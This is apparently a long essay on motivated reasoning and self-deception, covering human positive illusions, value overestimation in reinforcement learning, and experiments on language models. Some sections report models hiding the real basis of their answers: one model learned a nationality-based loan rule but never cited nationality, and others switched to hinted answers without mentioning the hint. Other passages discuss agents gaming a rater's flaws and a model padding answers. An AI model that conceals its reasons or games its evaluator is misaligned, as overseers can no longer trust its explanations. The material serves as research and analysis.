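Taylor and Brown had already argued in 1994 that their theory didn't depend on whether depressed people are accurate, since healthy people may be biased either way. This is true, but depressive realism had been the most striking evidence that accuracy goes with feeling bad, and Baumeister used similar evidence to argue against very accurate views. Without it, there is much less reason to think that accuracy makes people miserable.

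### Doing better

In 2001 Robins and Beer reported that students who overrated their academic ability felt better in the short term, but didn't earn better grades or graduate more often. Their well-being and interest in their studies also declined over their years at college. This decline conflicts with the average long-term benefit that Dufner and colleagues found. One possible reason is that students are regularly graded on their academic work, whereas people who overrate a trait like charm may never get comparable feedback.

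People also get regular feedback about their finances. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (2020), by David de Meza and Chris Dawson, used a survey that followed about 1,600 British people for 18 years to compare their financial expectations with what happened the following year. People with realistic expectations had higher well-being than both optimists and pessimists. This counts against the idea that illusions are generally good for people, but it isn't decisive. Anyone whose income unexpectedly falls will count as an optimist that year, and the lost income could make them unhappy even if their optimism did no harm.

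In *A Glass Half Full of Money*, Joe Gladstone and Justin Pomerance (2025) analysed surveys of more than 140,000 people and found that optimists had saved more, particularly among people on low incomes. They measured a general tendency to expect good things, but not whether those expectations were wrong. People with little money may need to believe that saving will make a difference before they start, and that belief may be accurate.

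The evidence on health is similarly mixed. In a 1992 study that Taylor and Brown describe, men who knew they had HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men who knew they didn't have the virus. Their optimism was almost certainly inaccurate at the time. Yet the more optimistic men with HIV took better care of their health and relied less on avoidance to cope, though looking after themselves may also have given them reason to be optimistic. But the people at risk of Huntington's disease who planned their lives as if they were healthy may have retired too late.

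An illusion does less harm if it fades when someone has a decision to make. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) found some evidence that this fading happens. People who had been weighing whether to do something felt worse, thought less of themselves and saw more risk in their lives than people who had been planning how to carry out a decision. A man might therefore assess fairly realistically whether to open a restaurant and become overconfident only after he has signed the lease, when confidence could help him get through the first year. But overconfidence would also make him slower to notice that the restaurant was failing. And people may still be too hopeful while they decide, even if they are less biased than usual.

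### Could evolution favour a false belief?

Natural selection should generally favour true beliefs, since an animal that is wrong about food or predators won't live long. In *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett ask whether there are exceptions. To count as one, a false belief must have helped people survive or reproduce systematically, not through occasional luck. The benefit must come from the belief itself, so a side effect of a generally useful way of forming beliefs doesn't qualify. Finally, cautious behaviour alone must not explain the benefit equally well.

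The last requirement excludes many apparent examples. A walker can jump back from every curved stick without mistaking sticks for snakes. If jumping loses her 1 point and a bite loses her 1,000, she should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above one in 1,000, even if she correctly believes that the thing is almost certainly a stick.

McKay and Dennett think only positive illusions, of the candidates they considered, meet the standard. A woman who overestimates her strength may try harder or recover better from a setback, and this may work only if she believes in her strength. The belief could still qualify if the benefit came only from persuading others, as in Trivers's theory, because the belief would make her persuasive.

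Wilson and Lynn (2010) think adaptive false beliefs are far more common than McKay and Dennett allow, but they consider positive illusions a weak example. Evidence on well-being can't settle whether positive illusions are adaptive, because people who feel better don't necessarily have more surviving children. An adaptive illusion may also be bad for the person who has it. Overconfidence, for example, could have spread because a few people who took great risks left many descendants, even if most risk-takers fared badly.

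Whether positive illusions involve exploitation therefore depends on what the brain is predicting. If it predicts how someone will feel, flattering thoughts probably deserve a fairly high score, since people who have them tend to feel slightly better both now and later. If it predicts how well the person's life will go, it may overrate the same thoughts when the person is choosing a degree or planning finances, though nobody has shown that these thoughts make most people worse off. A value function doesn't predict accuracy, so the man's mistake about his driving doesn't by itself show that his brain has overrated anything.

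## Do AI agents exploit their own value estimates or reason towards wanted answers?

Researchers can compare an artificial agent's predicted reward for every action with the reward that follows, whereas nobody can directly measure what a person's brain predicts about a flattering thought. They have found that the predictions of the agent's critic, the part that estimates reward, often mislead the agent even though it receives real rewards that should correct them. A policy that exploits a fixed reward model doesn't get this correction.

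### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the value of each action in each situation. To update an estimate, it adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action available next. It takes that second value from its own estimates, so errors in them can carry into the update.

Suppose five actions are each worth exactly 10, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −3 and +3. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the five averages 12. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the general rule. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average by

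ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With two actions the excess is 1, and with 20 it is 2.7. The excess disappears if one action is so much better than the rest that errors can't change which action ranks first.

Overrating the best-looking of ten jobs leads only to harmless disappointment, but the same error does more damage in a critic because the critic then learns from the inflated value. With a discount of 0.9, an overestimate of 2 makes the critic overrate the previous step by 1.8, and the error spreads back to earlier steps. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that in a bad case, an agent with five actions at each of 60 steps could be expected to learn the best route to a goal worth 1 only if the critic's errors stayed below about 0.01. In their robot simulations, one type of critic often gave values at least 10 too high, although no route could earn more than 1.

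In the clearest example, *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gave an agent playing roulette 170 possible $1 bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, and the option to walk away, which pays $0. After 100,000 trials of every option, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. A few lucky wins had made some bets look valuable. Every bet leads back to the same table, where the agent could place one of those bets next, so the estimates for all the others rose too.

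An agent that acted on these values would keep betting forever, whereas one that chose at random would walk away after about 170 bets. This meets all four conditions for exploitation, even though the agent has seen thousands of losses. With the discount of 0.95 that van Hasselt used, the average prediction error for a bet is about −0.05 + 0.95 × 22.65 − 22.65, or −$1.2, so the critic does lower its estimate. But after 100,000 trials it moves only a hundred-thousandth of the way towards each new result, or about a thousandth of a cent. When the step size shrank more slowly, the estimates were still about $9.60. Experience can therefore take a very long time to correct an evaluator that learns mostly from its own predictions.

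### When the agent never tries the overrated action

Developers sometimes use offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent entirely on existing records, because letting the agent experiment with robots or patients would be expensive or dangerous. Suppose that hospital records show treatment A to be worth 10 and contain no cases of treatment B, which the critic estimates is worth 14 when it is really worth 6. An agent that could act would try B, find it worth less than predicted, and lower the estimate. An offline agent keeps preferring B throughout its training because, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, no new experience arrives to correct the error. Similarly, the woman who leaves her bills in the drawer doesn't see the evidence that could correct her beliefs.

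Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an agent's learning depends on choosing its own actions. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment in which two young animals saw the same things, but only the one that controlled where they went learned to see properly. In the AI version, two agents with the same design learned to play Atari video games from the same data in the same order, but only one chose the moves.

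The passive agent generally played badly, although its partner learned well from the same data. In about 12 of 57 games it greatly overrated some actions, and the error grew with training. In most of the games examined closely, even an exact copy of a skilled agent soon got worse when it continued training only on the original's play. Passive agents did better when the active one made more random moves, presumably because the data then covered more of the actions that a good player avoids.

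Overestimation was only part of the problem. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive critic on the active critic's predictions instead of its own, it stopped overestimating, but the passive agent still failed to learn in all except the easiest games. They think the main cause is that neural networks poorly estimate the value of actions that are rare in the data. An agent that acts on a wrong estimate gets data that reveals the error, whether the estimate was too high or too low.

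### Second opinions and pessimism

Van Hasselt trained two critics on separate experience and used one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. In the example with five equal actions, the first critic gives its top-rated action a value of 12. The second critic has different errors, so its estimate for that action averages 10, the correct value. If some actions are better than others, the method tends to underestimate the best action's value, because the first critic sometimes picks a worse one. In the roulette game, the estimates came close to the true values much sooner than with a single critic.

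Most later systems adopted Double DQN, a version that needs less computation because its second critic is just an older copy of the first, and so shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado found in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. When they trained two critics that shared most of one network, overestimation fell in 42 games, scores improved in 47, and the overall score was 31% higher.

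But reducing overestimation did not always improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the critics often erred in the other direction and underestimated, and the overall gain was 23%. In a test on 11 games, giving each of these networks its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and made the agents play much worse.

If developers can't remove the error, they usually prefer it to be on the low side. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that underrating an action may only slow the agent's progress, whereas overrating one actively draws the agent towards it. Some agents therefore use the lower of two critics' estimates. For offline training, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule:

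value used = estimated value − penalty for lack of data

If treatment B has an estimate of 14 and a penalty of 6, it scores 8. Treatment A has an estimate of 10 and, because it has plenty of data, a penalty of only 0.5, so it scores 9.5 and the agent chooses it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) instead proposes keeping the agent's actions close to those in the data, where the critic's estimates can be checked.

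Pessimism can go too far. Conservative Q-learning, a method from 2020, lowers the critic's values for actions that the policy is likely to choose but that are missing from the data. *RankQ* (2026) argues that because nothing limits this effect, long training can make the values very low and rule out actions that may be good. Newer versions limit the effect, but *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained offline still often do far worse for a while when they first start to act and learn from the results. *SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimates as the main problem in the field.

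### Language models that settle on a hinted answer

These agents overrate actions without arguing for them. Several experiments suggest that language models, which do give reasons, sometimes argue towards an answer favoured by something other than the evidence.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, a label marking one option as correct, or an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option. Models switched most often when they had to explain an answer that appeared to be their own, and least often in response to the label. They switched least on algebra problems and much more on common-sense questions. People also lean further towards the outcome they want when the evidence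 is hard to interpret.

The reasoning often didn't mention the hint. For those cases, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate program to predict whether the model would switch, using the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Given one response that would switch and one that wouldn't, the program could tell which was which about 65 to 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. So the outcome was only partly settled in advance. In one model, the hinted option was easy to detect in the internal activity at the start of the reasoning and near the end, but almost undetectable in the middle.

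Switching can be correct. Suppose a model gives B a 60% chance, A 20%, and two other options 10% each. An expert who is right 80% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other options, then picks A. By Bayes' rule, A now has a 75% chance. A model that switches to A has reasoned well, and its only fault is leaving the expert out of its explanation. The experiment doesn't show that the model wanted A to be true, or that a learned evaluator inside it overrated A.

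A second experiment, reported in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models something closer to a motive by telling them to adopt one of eight political or social identities. This made them up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to read scientific evidence on gun control correctly when the correct reading suited that identity. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

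Those figures are the largest effects, not averages. It is also hard to say whose motive they reflect. A model is trained on text by people who engage in motivated reasoning, so when it is prompted to answer as a partisan, it may reproduce a partisan's mistakes without sharing the motive. It gains nothing from defending the identity it was assigned. The behavior resembles human motivated reasoning, but these results don't show that it has the same cause.

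### Learning a reason without naming it

In the third experiment, a reward did shape the reasoning. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of one small model, used invented loan applicants. The instructions told the model to judge whether each applicant would repay, but the training rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. It learned to follow this rule about 99.5% of the time. Its answers mentioned nationality 44% of the time, hardly more than before training, and never gave nationality as a reason.

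Instead, the model treated the same facts differently depending on nationality. When a Canadian's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, it treated the shortfall as a minor concern, but it treated the same shortfall as a high risk of default for an otherwise identical American.

The researchers then kept the written reasoning but swapped the nationality in the application. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the reasoning mostly determined the recommendation and didn't just justify a decision the model had already made. This is close to Kunda's account of how people reach a wanted conclusion.

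The model's silence about nationality can be explained without concealment. Training can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces, and this model had learned as a chatbot not to judge people by where they come from. When the researchers rewarded it for decisions based on income minus expenses, a respectable reason for refusing a loan, it often gave that reason. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, also found that rationalization became more common during reinforcement training.

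Still, the loan model wasn't exploiting an evaluator. A fixed rule supplied its reward, the training method uses no critic, and the model earned nearly all the available reward. The Q-learning agents do exploit a learned evaluator inside them, but they don't produce reasons, so none of these experiments shows evaluator exploitation and motivated reasoning in one system. Researchers could look for both by giving a language model a critic that rates unfinished lines of thought, letting it continue the highest-rated ones, and checking whether its answers are worse than those of a model that picks lines at random.

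### Would any capable agent do this?

In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes doubts that anyone could build a practical artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do most of what people can) whose desires have no effect on its beliefs. If motivated reasoning evolved to help people persuade each other, engineers could leave it out of an AI. Byrnes accepts that persuasion may play some part, but thinks the problem is more basic.

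Byrnes argues that an AI that can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn has the same loophole as people, because its goals will affect which evidence it looks for and which thoughts it pursues. An AI that can't do this could avoid the problem, but he says it would be less competent or slower to learn, and he doubts that it would ever do innovative science as well as people do.

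He also thinks the bias may not matter much, because a sufficiently clever AI would see that accurate beliefs are useful and learn habits that correct for its own wishes, as people do when deciding whether to take an umbrella. He jokingly suggests that developers could train it in rationality, but thinks it would probably seek out the training itself.

The weakest step may be the inference that an AI that directs its own thinking will be biased. An AI could choose what to investigate by how much it expects to learn, rather than by how appealing the answer would be. It would then attend to the possible failure of a widget because the outcome is uncertain. Byrnes could reply that an AI with limited time must also judge which facts are worth knowing, and that this judgment depends on its goals. But a goal can make a question important without making one answer more appealing to think about.

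Two kinds of system would count against his view, and the first is an AI that does innovative science at a human level but can't direct its own thinking. In 2023 he gave GPT-4 as an example of an AI that can't direct its own thinking. Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so people may disagree about whether they can. He would need to specify what counts as directing one's own thinking before anyone could use these models' discoveries as evidence.

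The other is an AI that directs its own thinking and shows no bias, even before it has had a chance to learn corrective habits. Researchers could look for one by adapting the experiments on people. They would reward an agent if a randomly chosen company won a contract, with the agent unable to influence the outcome. They would let the agent decide what to read and think about, then ask it to estimate the company's chances. Byrnes's account predicts that the agent will spend more effort on reasons why its company might win, and that this bias will fade if mistaken forecasts start to reduce its reward. If capable agents looked equally hard for reasons on both sides from the start, that would be evidence against his argument.

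## What limits the exploitation of evaluators in people?

Byrnes expects a capable AI to become less biased once mistaken forecasts reduce its reward. People also learn from their mistakes, which may be one reason why hardly anyone imagines dinner instead of eating it or spends a salary they have only imagined. But most pleasant thoughts lose their appeal long before they do any damage, so learning is probably not the only limit.

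### Learning from what happens

Byrnes's example of the forgotten umbrella, in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, depends on a harm that is direct, immediate and personal. Getting wet corrects a woman's belief about what is in her bag and lowers the value her brain gives to leaving home without looking. The second correction matters more for exploitation because it corrects the evaluator.

Suppose she never looks, and she gets soaked one day in five, losing 10 points each time. Leaving without looking is worth −2 on average. If her brain starts by valuing it at 0 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each day's result, the estimate will average about −1.0 after a week and −1.8 after three weeks. If looking in the bag takes 1 point of effort, she should start looking after about a week.

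She never has a day like that because of a mistaken view about trade policy. Her vote is very unlikely to change the policy, so it will affect her in the same way whatever she believes. It may take years to learn how well the policy worked, and by then she would struggle to connect any loss with her opinion. Byrnes suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on public events, could help a little, because people who forecast wrongly would lose money.

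Even prompt feedback sometimes corrects beliefs very little. The football fans in Massey and colleagues' study stayed too hopeful all season, although they learned the results every week. The small payments can't be the whole reason, because if people update their beliefs from what they sense and not from reward, results should correct their forecasts without any payment. Perhaps the fans saw the evidence but chose which part of it to think about, for example by blaming each defeat on an injury or a bad referee.

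Correction also needs repetition. A person packs a bag thousands of times but may choose a career only once or twice, so by the time she learns that she overrated one, she has few chances to apply the lesson. The woman who leaves her bills in the drawer avoids the feedback that would correct her.

### Imagined rewards wear out

People can imagine rewards easily and at any time, so it is puzzling that they bother with real ones. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people use up imagined rewards too early, which he calls premature satiation. In his theory, an emotional reward depends on an appetite that takes time to build. People who can have the reward whenever they like will take it before the appetite has built up, and enjoy it very little.

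Ainslie traces this impatience to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones:

value now = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose a runner likes to daydream about winning a race. Skipping straight to the finish is worth 4 points, but if she first spends ten minutes imagining the race, the finish is worth 10. Let k be 0.2 per minute. Twenty minutes before she starts, the full version is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, and skipping is worth 4/5, or 0.8, so she plans to imagine the whole race. When she starts, the full version is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, and skipping is worth 4, so she skips to the finish.

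A real race protects her from this because she can't make it finish early. Ainslie thinks people therefore do better when they tie their feelings to fairly rare and surprising events that they don't control. His theory also gives people a reason to care whether a pleasant belief is true. Anyone can imagine at any moment that a stranger has admired her work, but the thought soon stops being pleasant. The same would happen to the belief if she could adopt it at will. Real praise keeps its value because she has to wait for it.

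Carey Morewedge, Young Eun Huh and Joachim Vosgerau found that repeatedly imagining eating a food can reduce people's appetite for it. In *Thought for Food* (2010), they asked people to imagine 33 small actions one at a time. Some imagined putting 30 coins into a laundry machine and eating three sweets, while others imagined three coins and 30 sweets. Everyone could then eat from a bowl of the same sweets, and those who had imagined eating 30 ate fewer. Imagining moving sweets into a bowl didn't have this effect. People also ate less cheese after imagining eating cheese, but not after imagining eating sweets. They wanted the imagined food less but didn't expect it to taste worse.

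These experiments support the idea that imagined rewards fade, but they don't test Ainslie's explanation, since nobody had the chance to skip ahead. Repeated imagining also made people less eager for the real food, so when a fantasy wears out, some of the desire for the real thing may fade too. A graduate who has pictured her first day at work 30 times might tire of the daydream and also want the job less. She would then spend less time daydreaming but wouldn't write any more applications.

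The fading isn't reliable either. A few imagined bites may increase appetite, as they seemed to do for the children waiting for a second marshmallow. People with maladaptive daydreaming return to their fantasies for hours a day. Ainslie's theory might account for this if a long plot with fixed characters makes it harder to skip to the best part, but that is a guess.

### Needs that a thought can't meet

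Hunger has a more dependable safeguard. The stomach, the gut and several hormones track how much food has arrived, and imagining a meal barely changes their signals. In Byrnes's model, innate circuits then keep the hungry person uncomfortable, whatever her learned evaluator has predicted. If her brain expects 5 points of relief from imagining soup and none comes, the prediction error is −5, and imagining soup loses some of its appeal as a way to deal with hunger. Severe pain, thirst and itching have a further safeguard, because they can hold her attention even when she doesn't want to think about them.

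During the Second World War, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues in Minnesota roughly halved the food of 36 male volunteers for about six months. The men thought, talked and dreamed about food, and some took to reading cookbooks, but none of this made them less hungry. Their interest in imaginary food grew as they starved, so a fantasy apparently doesn't wear out while a strong bodily need keeps renewing it. The fantasies didn't replace eating either, and the men stayed thin because the researchers controlled their meals.

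This safeguard covers only the needs that the body can measure. The body can't detect an overdraft, and high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a person can neglect either for years without discomfort. People can also interfere with the signal. Coffee makes a tired driver feel more awake but doesn't replace sleep. Tiredness is largely innate, so this doesn't exploit a learned evaluator, but the driver may learn to overrate driving through the night because the coffee hides how tired it makes him.

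### Considering only a few options

People may also exploit their own evaluators less because they don't search very hard. In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, error accounts for about 0.82 points of the best-looking option's score when there are five options, and about 2.29 points when there are 1,000.

But a wider search also finds better options in that example, so a weak search is safer only if some of the evaluator's errors are much larger than usual. Suppose one plan in 10,000 looks wonderful but would be ruinous. Someone who considers five plans has a 0.05% chance of finding such a plan. The chance rises to 9.5% with 1,000 plans and 99.8% with 60,000, the number of samples Gao and colleagues used in their largest test.

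The AI researcher Alex Turner says he usually considers three plans at most. If most people are like him, any one decision will rarely include a plan they badly misjudge, but the risk adds up over many decisions. Someone who makes ten decisions a day and considers five options for each will consider 10,000 options in 200 days. If one option in 10,000 is ruinous, she should come across one about twice a year. Whether she can learn from the first few depends on how much damage they do.

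Searches also build on earlier ones. A man who has stayed up too late playing games on 100 evenings doesn't need to sort through many excuses on the next, because the one that worked before comes to mind first. He considers only one excuse, but years of practice have selected it. This makes him more like a policy after reinforcement learning than like someone who picks the best of a few random samples.

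Other people can also search for what tempts a person. A company that makes gambling machines can test many designs and keep those that hold players longest. A fraudster who tells his story to hundreds of people learns which version they believe. His victim may consider only one investment in a month, but the fraudster has already discarded the less tempting versions of it.

### Habits and norms of checking

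Some people look for flaws in their own plans even when nothing forces them to. Byrnes thinks they have changed how the search feels, partly by making it less painful to be wrong. For example, they might avoid treating their opinions as part of who they are, or work out in advance how they would manage if a belief turned out to be false. He thinks they have also come to like seeing themselves as people who check for flaws. He recommends imagining the benefits of this habit and spending time with others who admire it.

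In his example, the widget designer stopped looking for flaws because the thought of failure was worth −5 to her and a clever insight only +1. If she learns to regard a flaw as ordinary, the −5 might shrink to −2. If she is also proud of being thorough, that might add 3. With the +1 for the insight, the whole thought is then worth +2, so she keeps looking for flaws even though the thought of failure is still unpleasant.

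Some evidence suggests that people who value open-minded thinking do it better. *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) reviews studies that used a questionnaire on "actively open-minded thinking", with questions such as whether people should consider evidence against their beliefs. Those who score highly tend to collect more information and judge arguments more accurately. They are also less likely to fall for fake news and better at forecasting basketball results and world events.

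These are correlations, and people who enjoy weighing evidence may score highly because they are already good at it. But Cusimano and Lombrozo point out that training in reasoning seldom helps people outside the subject where they learned it. Skills are hard to transfer in general, but the two psychologists suspect that people also don't always want to reason impartially.

Several of the studies they review support this. In one, people read about someone whose spouse was seriously ill and, according to a doctor, unlikely to recover. They were asked what this person would believe on the evidence alone, and what the person ought to believe. Their answers to the second question were more hopeful, especially among those who thought hope would help the patient. In another study, a newly married man had a 70% chance of divorce, based on the evidence. Participants thought he was more justified in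 believing the chance was zero than in believing it was 70%. They also agreed more strongly that he had enough evidence for his belief when he believed the chance was zero.

People approve of some hopeful mistakes but not others. They thought that someone deciding whether to open a small business should judge the chances accurately, but that an owner who had already opened one should be overconfident. Their advice depends on the effect they expect the belief to have. It may often be good advice, since a cheerful husband may well comfort a dying wife. But when a norm approves of a hopeful belief, the person who holds it has one less reason to check whether it is true. The newly married man, for example, might have wanted to think about his finances.

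Noticing one's own bias may not help much in such cases. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, challenge the usual assumption that bias persists because people can't see it. Someone who thinks it would be disloyal to suspect a friend of theft may know that loyalty is affecting her judgment and consider that a virtue.

Social pressure can also directly discourage checking. People blame others for beliefs they consider bad, and try to form, or at least report, the beliefs others want them to have. A member of a political party may lose friends by doing what Byrnes recommends. Kunda argues that people need a justification for a conclusion they want, but this limit is similarly weak because a sympathetic audience will accept a poor justification.

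### Do people's values keep them from being fooled?

In 2022 Turner offered a different reason why people don't usually exploit their own evaluators. He argued that people's values guide their search for plans, rather than serving as a score they try to raise. He was writing about AI design, but his argument relies on claims about people.

He imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school and who can choose what the boy will care about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first, the boy does his homework either way.

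The boy who cares about ratings then begins to notice flaws in his mother's judgment. She has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans that involve the teacher slightly higher, so the boy starts to spend more time near him. If the boy became clever enough, he might find that his model of his mother would give a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, to drawing a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard. He would then have every reason to draw it. The boy who cares about working hard could make the same discovery, but it wouldn't motivate him to draw the pattern, because scribbling isn't work.

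Turner thinks people are like the boy who cares about work. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used an evaluator, but his goal is to have a fun day. He would be like the other boy only if his main goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

In Turner's account, values of this kind don't need to be perfect. A liking for sweets consists of thousands of small learned influences, such as a tendency to plan a trip to the shop when hungry. If a few of them vanished, the person would still like sweets. The influences only have to work in the situations the person gets into, whereas they would have to evaluate every conceivable plan correctly if a powerful search were looking for whatever triggered them most strongly.

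Reflection adds a further protection, because values also affect what people decide to think about. In Turner's story, the boy who cares about work arrives at school and his friends start talking about a video game. He expects that staying would make him daydream about the game in his maths lesson and learn less, so he finds an excuse to walk away. Turner thinks that intelligent agents with almost any values would also avoid things that would distort their later choices, since being fooled would get them less of what they care about.

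Byrnes disagreed with Turner's argument at first. He thinks human brains choose plans more or less by looking for ones that an internal evaluator rates highly. The argument seemed to him to count only against simple evaluators that never learn and that face a huge range of strange plans. After they talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to unclear writing. He had meant to criticise agents whose main or only aim is a high rating, not all agents that rate their plans.

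This clarification makes the argument more plausible but narrower. A person may find the mistakes in her evaluator without wanting to, as the language model that padded its answers did.

Another critic argued that even sincere values have unclear boundaries. An AI that values making diamonds might think of a cheaper method that leaves some impurities, and it would have to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. The more methods it considers, the more likely it is to find one whose product it wrongly counts as a diamond. The hard-working boy could have the same problem. If he really learned to value doing difficult things, he might keep signing up for harder courses and getting worse marks. A defender of Turner replied that an agent with sincere values would at least try to avoid such mistakes, whereas one that cares only about ratings would welcome them. That is a real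 difference, but the boy can notice his mistake only if he also cares about something besides difficulty.

In a third objection, a commenter pointed out that people often fall for scams and cults, or invent bizarre ideologies. Turner answered that in most of these cases somebody else is working to make the idea persuasive. The commenter accepted this for some cases but thought many strange belief systems came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas and said he now thought dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed.

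Motivated reasoning is perhaps the most awkward case for Turner's argument. The game player in *Why Motivated Reasoning?* cares about being rested, and nobody is trying to deceive him. Turner's argument implies that the player should foresee that he will make excuses at 10 pm and guard against them. Some people do, by setting an alarm or uninstalling the game, but many don't.

Turner's own account suggests why. He says that a person's active values steer their decisions about what to think. Outside the school, the boy's desire to work was active, and it led him away from his friends. Late in the evening, the player's desire to keep playing is active, and it can just as easily lead him to think that half an hour won't matter. Reflection then serves the active desire, possibly at the expense of the others. To guard against fooling himself, the player would first have to consider that he might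 be doing so, and he can avoid that unpleasant thought like any other.

The protection also requires that people mind being fooled. Byrnes says that almost everyone would like to have accurate beliefs, and this should help in most cases. But the participants who approved of the newly married man's certainty apparently thought that some things matter more than accuracy.

Turner knows of no way to completely avoid the optimizer's curse, the overrating that comes from picking the option that looks best, but he thinks it comes in degrees. If he is grumpy while considering one of three research projects, he may turn down the best of them. He might occasionally make a serious mistake this way, but he doesn't expect it to kill him. His view is compatible with motivated reasoning, since it predicts that people will fool themselves in ordinary ways but seldom go looking for the equivalent of the scribbles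 on the blackboard.

An experiment could test whether people protect their judgment as he suggests. Researchers would pay participants for accuracy, plus a bonus if one of two answers turned out to be true. Before seeing the evidence, each participant could choose whether to learn which answer carried the bonus. Knowing this could only bias them, so participants who foresee the bias and care about being right should choose not to know.

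### Which limits have the best evidence?

The evidence is firmest for bodily need, because people can't survive on imagined food, but this limit protects only a small part of life. The evidence is next strongest for correction by outcomes. Experiments on animals leave little doubt that prediction errors can change what a brain values, but the evidence that outcomes reduce motivated beliefs is more mixed, and so are the results of paying people to be accurate. Even so, correction is probably the most important limit, because it applies wherever a mistake quickly and noticeably affects the person who makes it.

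The wearing out of imagined rewards ranks third. Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to imagine different things, so their results show cause and effect, but only for food and over a few minutes. Ainslie's wider theory fits everyday experience but has been tested much less. Norms and habits of checking rank lower because most of the evidence is correlations with a questionnaire.

The case for weak search rests on arithmetic and AI experiments, while Turner's argument rests mainly on thought experiments and his impressions of his own thinking. Either could matter a great deal, but weak search would be easier to test in people. Researchers could ask people to choose a flat from either five or 500 randomly selected listings, then ask a year later how satisfied they were. A short list would have protected people if those who saw 500 listings ended up in worse flats. If they were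 more disappointed but lived in better flats, the wider search would have done them no harm.
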